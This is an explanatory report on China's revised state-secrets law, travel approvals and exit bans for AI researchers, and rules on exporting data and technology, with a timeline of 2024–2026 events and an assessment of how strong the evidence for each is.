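# China's state-secrets law and travel controls on AI researchers

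## What AI know-how is and how it leaves a country

Since early 2024 the Chinese government has tightened controls meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) technology, and the people who understand it, inside the country. It revised its Law on Guarding State Secrets and added to its rules on exporting data and technology. According to press reports from 2026, it also began requiring leading AI staff at private firms to get permission before going abroad. Many states restrict the travel of weapons scientists, and China now appears to be doing something similar with commercial engineers, some of whom work for companies that publish models for anyone to download.

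Whether such controls can work depends on what they have to keep in the country. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. To train one, a company runs text, images or other data through a program on thousands of chips, and the program adjusts the numbers until the model's answers are good enough. *AI know-how* means everything a group needs to train models as well as the leading companies do: the numbers, the code, the data, the training methods and the experience of people who have done it before.

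### The parts of AI know-how

A model's weights, also called parameters, are numbers stored in a file. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, reported on a Chinese draft that could restrict exports of models with two trillion parameters or more. At one byte per parameter, a common format, a model of that size takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model straight away or retrain it for another purpose. The weights are the product of training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field.

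A company can at least keep its weights on a few guarded servers and forbid copies on laptops. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, though thefts that the victim never noticed or kept quiet about would not be counted. Some companies publish their models' weights, called *open weights*, so nobody needs to steal them.

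Code copies just as easily and is harder to confine, because engineers need it on their own machines for their work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research institute RAND, notes that a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines. That is too much to memorize, but it fits on a laptop. Training data is bulkier. Much of it starts out as public web text, so a rival would probably want the cleaned and filtered selection, or just the method for cleaning it.

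Training methods can be simple enough to leak in conversation. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is compact enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. In language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Stealing a model yields only that model, while a stolen method can be used in every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the necessary chips, data and engineers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that developers increasingly leave such methods unpublished for commercial reasons, so there is more to keep secret.

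That leaves *tacit knowledge*, the skill and judgement that people carry and that nobody has fully written down. Research papers are full of gaps where it should be. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, tried to fill those gaps by machine, using a classification from the sociologist Harry Collins:

- *Relational* knowledge is what authors leave out because they assume that readers know the earlier work. The software recovers it by reading the code of related papers.
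- *Somatic* knowledge is a practitioner's feel for the work, such as sensing from the logs that something is off. The software approximates it by running its own version of the program and debugging it.
- *Collective* knowledge is the stock of tricks and conventions that a research community shares. The software infers it from many similar programs.

On 40 recent papers, the rebuilt programs performed within about 10 percent of the originals on average. But Li and colleagues count a decision as tacit only if someone can eventually recover it from papers, code and test runs. Their measurement therefore excludes anything a person could learn only from someone who already knows it, and anything from a company that publishes neither papers nor code.

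Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, came closer to testing judgement itself. They gave 11 language models the settings, code and first fifth of a real training run, and asked them to forecast the rest. Experienced engineers routinely make such forecasts when deciding whether to stop a run to save computing time. The researchers scored forecasts for 682 runs on a scale where 0 is equivalent to repeating the last value seen and 1 is a perfect forecast. On smooth curves of the model's error, the best language model scored 0.66, barely ahead of the 0.62 scored by a curve-fitting program given no details of the experiment. The gap was wider on the noisier curves of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, at 0.43 against 0.13. Spotting runs that are going to fail is arguably the skill laboratories most want from experienced engineers, but no method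 did it reliably.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model on public logs until it matched the best large one on the smooth curves. Part of an engineer's intuition can therefore now be transferred as a file. This seems to imply, though they do not say so, that a company's archive of training logs is worth stealing in its own right. People still have to move for the rest of that intuition to spread. In ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), an analyst at the Singapore institute RSIS said that when students and mid-career engineers cross borders less, "what stops moving is the tacit layer."

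### Routes out, and what could block them

| Route | What it carries | Control that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A person travels, emigrates or joins a foreign employer | Tacit knowledge, and any method short enough to remember | Permission before each trip (*prior approval*), a ban on leaving (*exit ban*), or limits on travel and new jobs after a sensitive post (*cooling-off period*) |
| Someone sends or steals files | Weights, code, data, documents | Government review of data sent abroad; access limits and monitoring inside the company |
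| A foreign buyer takes over a company, or the company relocates | Potentially everything, including the team | Review of foreign investment; a licence for exporting technology |
| Researchers publish results | Methods, code, open weights | Review before publication; approval of model releases |

In practice, these controls leave gaps. A travel rule does not stop an engineer from sharing know-how on a video call or joining a foreign firm's office in Beijing. A ban on sending files does not stop someone from passing on a method that can be explained in a sentence. Publication is the hardest route to undo, and the sale of a company is the most complete, since the buyer gets the files and, if the staff stay on, the people who understand them.

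Selling access to a model over the internet is hard to place among these. The weights stay on the owner's servers, but a customer may be able to ask enough questions to train an imitation on the answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include this "model extraction" in a catalogue of 44 ways to get at a developer's methods. The twenty experts who advised them worried most about the ones that work through people, such as bribes, extortion, seduction, a planted job applicant, or a friendly question at a conference. These are opinions about what an attacker could do, not a count of actual leaks. Still, a government that shares the experts' view will eventually consider restricting people.

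### Coercive secrecy

*Coercive secrecy* is secrecy that a state or employer maintains by restricting people who have not freely agreed to the restriction or cannot refuse it. An engineer who signs a nondisclosure agreement, or a physicist who accepts a security clearance along with a job, is not coerced in this sense, because each knows the terms beforehand and can turn the job down.

A company and a state may impose the same travel restriction. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list strict international travel policies among the measures a company would probably need to protect itself against a leading intelligence service's ordinary operations. They add on-site living quarters for protection against that service's top-priority operations. Someone who takes a job on those terms has agreed to them, but an engineer who joined a start-up and later hears from an official that foreign trips now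 need permission has not agreed to that rule. Neither have the engineer's children, whom the rule reportedly covers in some cases.

Some cases are less clear. Workers have little choice about signing a nondisclosure agreement if every employer in their industry demands one. And secrecy is coercive by this definition if people could not have refused the rule, even if they approve of it.

Even when the rule is the same, consent matters, partly because many people may know the same secret. One knowledgeable employee can be enough for a complete theft, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. Suppose 200 people know a method, and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks it that year is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. If each person's chance of leaking falls to 0.1 percent, the chance that nobody does rises to about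 82 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how much small differences in willingness can matter when many people hold the same secret.

A state can use threats as well as persuasion to lower the chance that any one person leaks know-how, and a person who cannot board a plane has fewer occasions to talk to a foreign employer. But these controls require continued surveillance, and a holder who disagrees with them may use any gap. Resentment of a shared rule could also raise everyone's chance of leaking at once, so those chances would no longer be independent and a leak would become more likely. The surveillance has to last as long as the method gives an advantage, which can range from weeks to years, depending on how soon others find it independently.

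Another way to protect know-how is to limit how many people have it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation, where each team sees only what it needs, as the central principle of protecting methods. They concede that the strictest form suits AI research badly, because researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas.

Consent does not guarantee secrecy, because loyal staff give things away in casual conversation and a willing employee can change sides. In May 2026 Damien Ma, the director of the research centre Carnegie China, favoured persuasion as a way to retain talent, saying that "carrots are more important than sticks". *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) relayed the remark from the newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao*. His remark was about keeping staff, which overlaps with keeping secrets but is not quite the same problem.

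### The main actors and a timeline

The State Council is China's cabinet and issues national regulations. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export controls and licenses technology exports. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection oversees the classification of state secrets and inspects the organisations that handle them. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and assesses the security of certain data transfers abroad. DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou that became known worldwide in early 2025 for cheap models with open weights. Alibaba is the e-commerce and cloud-computing group that develops the Qwen models.

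- **27 February 2024.** China's legislature adopts the revised Law on Guarding State Secrets, which takes effect on 1 May.
- **2025.** *The Wall Street Journal* reports that officials have told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, without banning such trips outright.
- **April 2026.** China blocks the American company Meta from buying Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots and a base in Singapore.
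- **26 May 2026.** Bloomberg reports that some AI professionals at private firms, Alibaba and DeepSeek among them, now need approval before travelling abroad. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026) carries the text.
- **July 2026.** The State Council publishes new border regulations, according to the Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*
- **15 September 2026.** The border regulations take effect. They allow exit bans on citizens who break technology-export rules and thereby endanger industrial or technological security.
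- **28 September 2026.** Bloomberg reports that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives need approval too.
- **16 October 2026.** MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology publish a draft that would ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI.
- **22 October 2026.** A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announces that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, have registered to release models openly and license them overseas, as ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) recounts.

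### How to read the evidence

Published law is the most reliable evidence here because anyone can check it. *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives the border regulations' terms and starting date without relying on an anonymous source. But the text of a law does not show how often officials use it, and a draft like the October list may change before it takes effect.

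The evidence for travel approvals for private-sector AI staff is weaker. Most of the public reporting on them goes back to Bloomberg's anonymous sources. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment, and Reuters wrote in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report. These limits are no reason to dismiss the report, since Bloomberg had more than one source and the account fits an older practice in which state-owned enterprises hold their senior executives' passports. But the many articles that repeat Bloomberg's reporting should count as one piece of evidence.

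Claims also become more definite as writers repeat them. Bloomberg credited the *Financial Times* with the news that authorities had barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China. A day later, Nusca stated it as fact and dropped the words "two of". 黃 was more careful with the September report on families and kept Bloomberg's caveats that the measure is not a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether the same rule applies to every restricted person's relatives.

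Inferences, especially about motive, need the most caution. Bloomberg's sources said the travel curbs were not necessarily linked to the Manus affair, although the timing makes them look like Beijing's response to it.

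## The 2024 state-secrets law and the people it binds

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets dates from 1988. The legislature revised it in 2010 and again in February 2024, and a translation by the Japanese trade agency JETRO, updated in March 2026, still lists the 2024 version as the latest. NPC Observer, a website that follows the Chinese legislature, has published a chart comparing the 2010 law, the 2023 draft and the final text. It shows that some of the restrictions foreign readers took to be new in 2024 had been law since 2010.

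The law puts detailed duties on people who handle classified matters, but only a general duty of secrecy on everyone else. An AI researcher's duties therefore depend mostly on whether an authorised body has classified something they work with.

### How information becomes a state secret

Under Article 2, a *state secret* is a matter that bears on national security and interests, that has been classified through a legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a limited time. Article 13 lists the fields that can contain state secrets: major state decisions, defence, diplomacy, economic and social development, science and technology, and state security and criminal investigation. It also includes any other matters that the National Administration of State Secrets Protection (the "secrecy administration") decides to add. In every field, the test is whether a leak could harm China's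 security or interests. That wording, unchanged since 2010, could cover almost any important technology.

In practice, lists narrow down what counts as a state secret. The secrecy administration, alone or with the central body responsible for a field, lists that field's secrets, giving each one's level, maximum term and the people who may know it. The 2024 revision added that the lists must be "necessary and reasonable" and rest on expert assessment. But officials only have to publish them to those concerned, and the secrecy administration's *Provisions on the Management of State-Secret Classification* (2025), in force since 1 May 2025, allow a list itself to be secret. An outsider therefore cannot simply look up whether a method of training AI models is on one.

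Article 14 classifies a state secret as *confidential* (秘密) if a leak would cause harm, *secret* (机密) if the harm would be serious, and *top secret* (绝密) if it would be especially serious. Article 20 usually limits the term of secrecy to 10, 20 and 30 years respectively. The 2025 rules allow terms of months or even days, which would suit an AI method whose advantage may not last a year. A matter stops being a state secret when its term ends, unless the body that classified it has already extended the term.

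Under Article 17, central and provincial bodies can classify information at all three levels, and the bodies of larger cities can classify at the lower two. They can authorise other organisations to classify, including a contractor doing secret work for them, though a contractor's authority covers only specific matters. An authorisation usually lasts five years at most, and its holder cannot pass it on. The 2014 rules, which the 2025 rules replaced, already allowed such authorisations for organisations doing secret research or production.

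The employee handling a matter within an organisation proposes its secrecy level, how long it should stay secret and who may know about it. A classification officer, by default the head of the organisation, approves the proposal and keeps a written record. An organisation without the power to classify must first protect the matter and then refer it to its superior body. If it has no superior body, it refers the matter to the ministry responsible for the field or to the secrecy administration.

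A technology that appears on no list can still be classified. If an unlisted matter meets the law's test, the State Council's *Regulations for Implementing the Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) give the organisation ten working days to report a proposed classification and the secrecy administration ten more to decide.

The 2024 law also lets the national or provincial secrecy administration grant classifying power directly in "special circumstances". The 2025 rules name some of these: the applicant has no superior body or no clear supervising ministry, or the secrets span several fields. Two American law firms read the clause as a provision for emergencies. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* gave the example of a decision that cannot wait for higher authorities, and Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* also mentioned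 urgency. Private companies often have no superior body in the rules' sense, so the clause may matter more to them than the law firms' reading suggests, provided they already do secret work.

### Derived secrets, combined data and contractors

Once a matter is secret, documents made from it usually become secret too. Article 18 calls this derivative classification, and the implementing regulations require it in four cases:

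- The new material is identical to the secret.
- It includes a part that the classifier marked as the sensitive point.
- It summarises, compiles or elaborates the secret.
- The original classifier has said that anything using the secret must carry the label.

Any organisation that handles the secret can do this, even if it has no classifying power of its own. Before the practice had its current name, the 2010 law already required bodies carrying out a superior's secret task to use that task's classification level. Under the 2025 rules, work arising from a secret task should stay unclassified if it does not summarise, compile or elaborate the secret content, so an engineer on a secret project can write code that is not secret. The rules do not mention AI models. A model fine-tuned on secret documents could plausibly count as a compilation of them, especially if it can reproduce passages, but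 that is an inference from the rules' general wording.

Article 36, new in 2024, requires organisations that hold state secrets to protect data that become secret only when combined or linked. For example, several million delivery records might show where a military unit is stationed, even if a single record reveals nothing. Under the 2025 rules, if combined data are precise or extensive enough to meet the law's test, and no list covers them, the holder must protect them and ask the central body in charge of the field to decide. Neither text specifies how many records or what degree of precision would meet the test.

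Private companies come into the system mainly through contracts. Article 41 requires a *secrecy qualification*, in effect a licence, for four kinds of business:

- making, copying, repairing or destroying the documents and devices that hold secrets
- integrating information systems that store or process them
- developing and producing weapons
- building secret military facilities

To do secret work, a company must generally have existed in China for at least a year, have no criminal record and have had no leaks in the past year. Its staff on the work must be Chinese citizens unless other state rules allow an exception. The client must sign a secrecy agreement with the company and check its qualification. For secret work outside the four categories, the client checks the company's competence and secrecy management instead. An AI company would probably need the systems integration qualification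 to adapt a language model for a ministry's secret network, but might not need it to analyse secret data on the ministry's own premises.

### From vetting to the cooling-off period

*Secret-related personnel* are people in posts that handle state secrets. The employer decides which posts those are, and Article 43 grades the people in them as core, important or ordinary. The law bases the grade on how far the work involves secrets, but doesn't define the grades further. Nanchang Hangkong University's 2018 rules match the grades to the three levels of secrecy, so that core staff are those who work with top-secret matters. This is a natural reading of the law, but it is only one university's practice.

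Before someone starts in a secret-related post, the employer's personnel department vets them. Former employers and universities must cooperate, and the police and state-security agencies can help on request. At Nanchang Hangkong University, the check covered nationality, political stance, conduct, education, career, main social ties and contacts with foreign organisations and people, and anyone with permanent residence abroad failed it. Successful candidates receive training and sign a secrecy pledge. They can turn the post down before they sign, so the secrecy is not coercive. It may become coercive if an employer designates someone's post as secret-related years after they started the job.

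Students can come under similar controls. The education authorities' 2016 rules on classified graduate research apply to students who take part directly in secret projects or handle many secrets in their studies. The rules limit most of these students to confidential matters, and a supervisor must apply for a student to have access to anything at the next level up.

From then on, every trip abroad needs permission. Article 45 forbids approval if the trip would endanger national security or cause major loss to national interests. The employer's personnel and secrecy offices give an opinion, and whoever normally approves its personnel and foreign-affairs matters decides. The traveller must take secrecy training beforehand and report on relevant events abroad. WilmerHale's note presents the permission requirement as new in the 2024 revision, but Article 37 of the 2010 law had identical wording.

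When the person leaves the post, the *cooling-off period* (脱密期) begins. The employer collects documents and devices, cancels access to secret systems, holds a formal reminder talk and sets the length of the period. During it, the person may not take a job or go abroad "in violation of provisions". *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, a Geotechnopolit blog post largely sympathetic to the law, described this as a ban on going abroad until the period ends. The restriction in the law is narrower, since a trip with the right permission violates nothing. The law does not show how often officials give that permission.

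Neither the law nor the implementing regulations give the length of the period. Xie Decheng's 2021 law-journal article *涉密型雇员流动的法律规制* ("Legal regulation of the mobility of secret-related employees") attributes to the secrecy administration periods of two to three years for core personnel, one to two years for important personnel and six months for ordinary personnel. These figures are second-hand and predate the 2024 revision, so they are best treated as a guide. After the period, the limits on employment end, but the duty to keep the secrets remains.

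Xie mainly objects that the employer chooses the length within the range. A company that wants to keep its engineers away from competitors has an incentive to choose the maximum and draw up a long list of forbidden jobs. An employee who objected in 2021 had no clear remedy, because it was uncertain whether to sue the company or the secrecy administration.

Xie describes a 2018 case in which a private company hired a researcher away from a rocket-engine institute in Xi'an, raising his annual pay from 120,000 yuan to about a million. The institute announced that he was an important secret-related employee with a two-year cooling-off period, and asked an arbitration panel to order him to return and spend that period there. Xie considers this a common misunderstanding among state defence companies, because the law does not require anyone to spend the period at their old employer. Still, the dispute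 shows that taking a private job can lead to a secrecy case, at least for someone leaving a state institute.

### What the 2024 revision changed

| Rule | 2010 law | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for trips abroad | Article 37 | Article 45, same wording |
| Limits on new jobs during cooling-off | Article 38 | Article 46 |
| Limits on going abroad during cooling-off | None stated | Article 46 |
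| Compensation for restricted staff | None | Article 43, amount left to other rules |
| Secrets formed by combining data | None | Article 36 |
| Review of existing secrets | "Regularly" | Every year (Article 24) |
| Work secrets | None | Article 64, details left to separate measures |

The limit on travel during the cooling-off period may not be entirely new. Nanchang Hangkong's 2018 rules counted people in that period as secret-related personnel and required them to be managed by their old grade, which would have made them subject to the ordinary travel rule. The revision probably turned a practice some employers already followed into an explicit legal duty for all employers.

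Article 43 now provides for "treatment or compensation" for secret-related personnel whose rights suffer because of secrecy. This addresses an objection Xie had raised three years earlier, that an engineer in a cooling-off period got nothing, while a colleague under a similar restriction from a non-compete agreement, which protects a company's own secrets, was entitled to payment for lost opportunities. The amount depends on other state rules, so the article alone does not show whether an AI engineer who gives up a large salary abroad would get anything close to that salary.

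### Work secrets

The addition that worried foreign companies most was the category of *work secrets*, which has little to do with travel. A work secret is information that state bodies and related units produce or obtain in their work, that is not a state secret, but that would have "certain adverse effects" if it leaked. The 2023 draft had required that a leak would obstruct the body's work or harm national security or the public interest. The final text loosened this requirement and left the details to separate measures.

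WilmerHale called the term "work secret" vague and open to arbitrary interpretation. It gave the example of a company that, during ordinary research on a business partner, comes across something an official later calls a work secret. The worry was plausible, because in 2023 Chinese authorities had raided several foreign consulting and due-diligence companies and detained staff.

Geotechnopolit replied that the clause is aimed at officials. China's Civil Servant Law of 2005 already required civil servants to keep work secrets. The United States has a comparable category, Controlled Unclassified Information, for sensitive but unclassified government material. Morrison Foerster's lawyers agreed that the idea was not new, but advised multinationals to take care with anything they receive from Chinese agencies or state-owned companies.

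The implementing regulations, issued after all three had written, mostly support Geotechnopolit. They require central state bodies to list the work secrets in their own fields, and they punish a serious leak with disciplinary action against the managers and staff responsible. They place no separate duty on an outsider who receives a work secret. Some doubt remains because "related units" means organisations that handle state secrets, including private contractors, and because other laws can go further. Geotechnopolit acknowledges that the 2023 Counter-Espionage Law requires all individuals and organisations to keep confidential any work secrets they know about counter-espionage.

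The clause is probably a minor concern for an AI lab. It could cover a ministry's unpublished plans for regulating AI, if an official shared them with the lab. It probably does not cover the lab's own training methods, because the lab did not produce them while performing a public function.

### Penalties

Prison terms for violations are set by the Criminal Law, not the State Secrets Law. As Xie notes, the Criminal Law punishes negligent as well as intentional leaks. Article 62 of the State Secrets Law provides for prosecution when a violation amounts to a crime. For lesser violations, the State Secrets Law provides for disciplinary action and confiscation of any illegal gains. If disciplinary rules do not apply to an employee, the secrecy administration presses the employer to deal with the matter. Companies with a secrecy qualification can lose it.

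Investigators can treat a secret as leaked without finding a foreign recipient. Under the secrecy administration's *Measures for Investigating and Handling Leak Cases*, in force since 2018, a secret that has left its permitted circle counts as leaked unless someone can prove that no unauthorised person learned it. A top-secret document also counts as leaked if nobody can find it within ten days, or within sixty days for documents at lower secrecy levels. The same applies to a secret stored on an internet-connected computer that an intruder has taken over. These rules are demanding for software engineers, who copy files constantly and work on networked machines.

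When investigators are unsure whether something was secret, or at what level, they can ask the secrecy administration, which normally has thirty days to answer. Employees can check a document for secrecy markings, but someone handling unmarked data may learn that officials regard it as secret only when that answer arrives, after the alleged leak.

### Whether the law reaches a private AI lab

Article 5 requires every company and citizen to keep state secrets, as Article 3 did in 2010. Officials present this duty as having no exceptions. 任 (2026), in *“4·15”全民国家安全教育日*, an article for China's national security education day, told readers that nobody is an "outsider" to secrecy. But this duty is much lighter than the rules on vetting, permission to travel and cooling-off, which apply to "organs and units". Article 7 defines these as state bodies and units involved with state secrets.

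Article 8 also uses the term "organs and units". WilmerHale overlooked the definition of that term when it said the article requires every organisation, whoever owns it, to set up a secrecy office even if it is unlikely to encounter a state secret. Local rules use the same definition, including Henan province's secrecy measures, which took effect in February 2026. Private ownership does not exempt a company, but a company with no state secrets has no secret-related posts.

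Article 34 applies to most AI companies regardless, because a company that runs an online AI service is very likely a network operator. It requires network operators to monitor what their users publish, stop the spread of suspected secrets, report them and help investigators. If a company fails to take remedial measures after a leak, or refuses to cooperate with an investigation, it risks a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan in serious cases, and the managers responsible risk 10,000 to 100,000 yuan each. These duties concern secrets that pass through the service and give officials no power over engineers' personal travel.

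How tightly the law restricts an engineer depends on her post, as two hypothetical cases show. The first engineer works for a private company building a secret information system for a ministry, with a language model to search its files. The company needs a secrecy qualification and a secrecy agreement with the ministry. It designates her post as secret-related, vets her, grades her and has her sign the pledge. She now needs permission for every trip abroad, including holidays. Going by Xie's figures, if she is graded as important and resigns, she can expect a year or two of limits on travel and new jobs.

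Her colleagues on the company's public chatbot are outside the regime as long as their posts involve no secrets, although a cautious employer might designate some of them anyway. Her husband and children are outside it too. Vetting may look at family ties, but Article 45 requires only the person in the post to get permission.

The second engineer works at a lab with no secret contracts and knows an unpublished method that makes training much cheaper. The method may be worth more to a foreign competitor than anything in the ministry's files. Yet the state-secrets law does not require him to be vetted, get permission to travel, or observe a cooling-off period when he resigns. His employer can hold him to a confidentiality or non-compete agreement, which Xie says is usual in private companies, but he owes those duties to the employer. His position changes only if the lab takes on secret work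 or someone classifies the method.

### Whether commercial AI research can be classified

China has separate rules for secrets in science. The *Provisions on Science and Technology Secrecy* (2015), issued by the Ministry of Science and Technology and the secrecy administration, cover plans, projects and results whose leak could weaken defence or public security, lower the international competitiveness of Chinese science and technology, hold back long-term economic and social development, or damage China's reputation, rights or foreign relations. A training method that gives Chinese labs a lead over American ones fits the competitiveness criterion. The details that classifiers should protect include "key technical know-how, parameters and processes", and the wording does not limit the rules to weapons or state laboratories.

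A private lab's work can also be classified. An organisation that produces something it thinks should be secret, but has no power to classify it, must protect it and apply to its superior body for classification. If it has no superior body, it applies to the ministry responsible for its field or, failing that, to the science department of its province. An individual can also submit a result to the province, once an evaluation has found it mature and reliable. The rules mostly call for classification at steps in managing publicly run research, such as approving a project or accepting its results. A lab that takes part in a state research programme is therefore much more likely to face the question of classification than one funded by private investment.

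If the lab's work were classified, staff who know the secret would have to report to the secrecy office before dealing with foreign researchers or businesses. They would also go through a secrecy review before publishing a paper, applying for a patent or speaking at a conference, and would have a cooling-off period when they left. The lab could not normally hire foreigners for a secret project, and it would need official approval to export the result or use it to start a company abroad. To protect careers, the rules bar employers from holding it against scientists, in promotions or prizes, that their secret work is unsuitable for publication.

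Several exceptions keep most of today's commercial AI research from being classified as state secrets. The 2015 rules forbid classifying anything already public in China or abroad, which excludes published papers and open weights. They also exclude anything whose spread is hard to control. That exception may cover a method that is quick to explain and known to 200 engineers who change jobs often, though an official could argue that controls on those engineers would contain it. In principle, science and technology should not be classified as top secret unless a leak would do especially serious harm.

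The most awkward obstacle is the ban in the 2025 classification rules on classifying trade secrets as state secrets. Read literally, the ban would prevent the classification of a private lab's unpublished training method, which is clearly a trade secret. But Xie wrote in 2021 that state secrets and trade secrets overlap in many private companies as well as state-owned ones, and that where they overlap completely, a serious leak should count as the state-secrets crime. A narrower reading could fit both the ban and Xie's view. On that reading, commercial value alone does not justify classification, but a method that meets the test for another reason, such as a military use, can still become a state secret. The 2025 rules do not specify which reading is correct.

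The government could probably classify some commercial AI research, most easily unpublished work with a military use or state funding. The rules do not show that it has ever done so at a private lab, and outsiders might not hear of it if it had. The reported travel approvals at Alibaba and DeepSeek are weak evidence of such classification, because officials may be relying on another legal basis or on informal pressure. If they are relying on the state-secrets law, someone must first have put those employees in secret-related posts. Article 45 would still not explain why some of the employees' spouses and children reportedly need permission too.

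## Rules on data, technology exports and trade secrets

A private AI lab that holds no state secrets still needs permission from the Cyberspace Administration to send some kinds of data abroad, and from the Ministry of Commerce to export some kinds of technology. Since July 2026, a State Council regulation has also treated sending engineers to a foreign subsidiary as a technology export. A lab must follow these rules even if it wants to share its know-how. Trade-secret law, by contrast, protects the lab's own interests, so it does not stop the lab from sharing its secrets with anyone it chooses.

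### Data that needs permission to leave

The Data Security Law of 2021 defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise. A lab's weights, code, training text and chat logs all fit that definition, but the law puts special limits on only some categories of data.

The most sensitive category is *core data*, which bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests. A company that breaks the rules on core data and harms China's sovereignty, security or development interests can be fined 2 to 10 million yuan. The State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, define a broader category, *important data*, as data from particular fields, groups or regions, or of a certain precision and scale, that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability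 or public health if leaked or misused. Ministries and local governments draw up the detailed lists.

A company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration before it sends important data abroad. Under provisions the agency issued in March 2024, a company can skip the assessment unless officials have told it, or announced publicly, that its data are important. Model weights are therefore not important data merely because they are valuable, though officials could designate them as important with a notice.

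Personal information has numerical thresholds. They depend on how many people's information the company has sent abroad since 1 January of the same year:

| Personal information sent abroad | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000 people, nothing sensitive | No filing |
| 100,000 to 1 million people, nothing sensitive; or sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 | A standard contract filed with the regulator, or certification by an approved body |
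| More than 1 million people; or sensitive information on 10,000 or more | A security assessment |

Sensitive information includes health, financial and biometric data and precise location. Operators of critical infrastructure face stricter rules. Exemptions cover staff records that an employer needs to manage people across borders, and personal information that a company collected abroad and only processed in China.

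To get an assessment, the company evaluates the risks itself before filing with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. The provincial office has five working days to check the paperwork, the national office has seven to accept the case, and the assessment normally takes up to 45 more. The whole process can therefore take 57 working days, or more than eleven weeks, and complicated cases can take longer.

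These thresholds could matter for training data. Text collected from the Chinese web contains many names and personal details, so a large dataset could include information on more than a million people even if the lab did not set out to collect it.

### The DeepSeek and Moonshot inquiry

Chat logs are a harder case because users can type anything into a chatbot, and the company may not know how sensitive it is. In September 2026, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the Cyberspace Administration was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot AI over such data. Moonshot is the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models.

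The inquiry followed a 10 September report by the American AI company Anthropic. The report accused seven Chinese companies of *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, in this case Anthropic's Claude. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) puts the alleged total at roughly 190 million exchanges. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of these, Moonshot for about 23 million and DeepSeek for more than 12 million, all within 14 days in July.

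Some of the questions allegedly came from the companies' own customers. Anthropic said Moonshot silently forwarded users' requests to Claude. If so, someone in China who thought they were using a Chinese chatbot could have been sending their questions to an American company.

The Cyberspace Administration summoned all seven companies but soon concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. Since Alibaba's alleged campaign was by far the largest, the regulator seems to care more about what the prompts contained than how many there were. *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026), a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, supports that reading. It reports that officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and staff, and that the government is worried about sensitive military, police and corporate data being exposed to the United States.

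These accounts all rely on The Information's unnamed sources. As of 22 September, regulators had not decided on any penalty and neither company had commented publicly. The underlying allegation comes from Anthropic, which is a competitor but was well placed to see what arrived on its own servers.

If the allegation is true, the companies may have broken several rules. Forwarding important data without an assessment can bring a fine of up to 10 million yuan in serious cases. The Personal Information Protection Law also generally requires a company to tell users and get their separate consent before sending their information abroad. But the case has little to do with keeping Chinese AI know-how in China, because distillation brings know-how into the country. The users' data would have leaked as a side effect.

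### How technology export licences work

China has two licensing systems for technology exports. The Export Control Law of 2020 covers military products, nuclear items, *dual-use* items with civilian and military uses, and anything else tied to national security, including technical documents. The dual-use list that took effect in December 2024 has no entry for language models. The law can still apply to an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or should know, that exporting it could endanger national security or help someone build weapons of mass destruction or commit terrorism.

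Commercial AI is more likely to fall under the 2001 Regulations on Technology Import and Export. They cover technology transferred abroad through trade, investment or technical cooperation, including patents, unpatented technical secrets and technical services. MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology publish a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. For all other technologies, the exporter only has to register the contract.

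Getting a licence takes two rounds:

1. The company applies to the commerce department of its province. Officials have 30 working days to review the technology and the proposed trade. If they approve, they issue a letter of intent.
2. Only then may the company hold substantive negotiations and sign a contract with the foreign recipient. It submits the signed contract, and officials have another 15 working days to grant or refuse the licence. The contract takes effect when they grant it.

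The steps take about nine weeks, not counting the negotiations. Their order lets officials object before a foreign buyer has seen much of the technology, if the company follows the rules.

### The AI entries now in force

The catalogue's prohibited section includes technologies as varied as rare-earth separation, satellite encryption and the making of xuan paper, which calligraphers use, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University.

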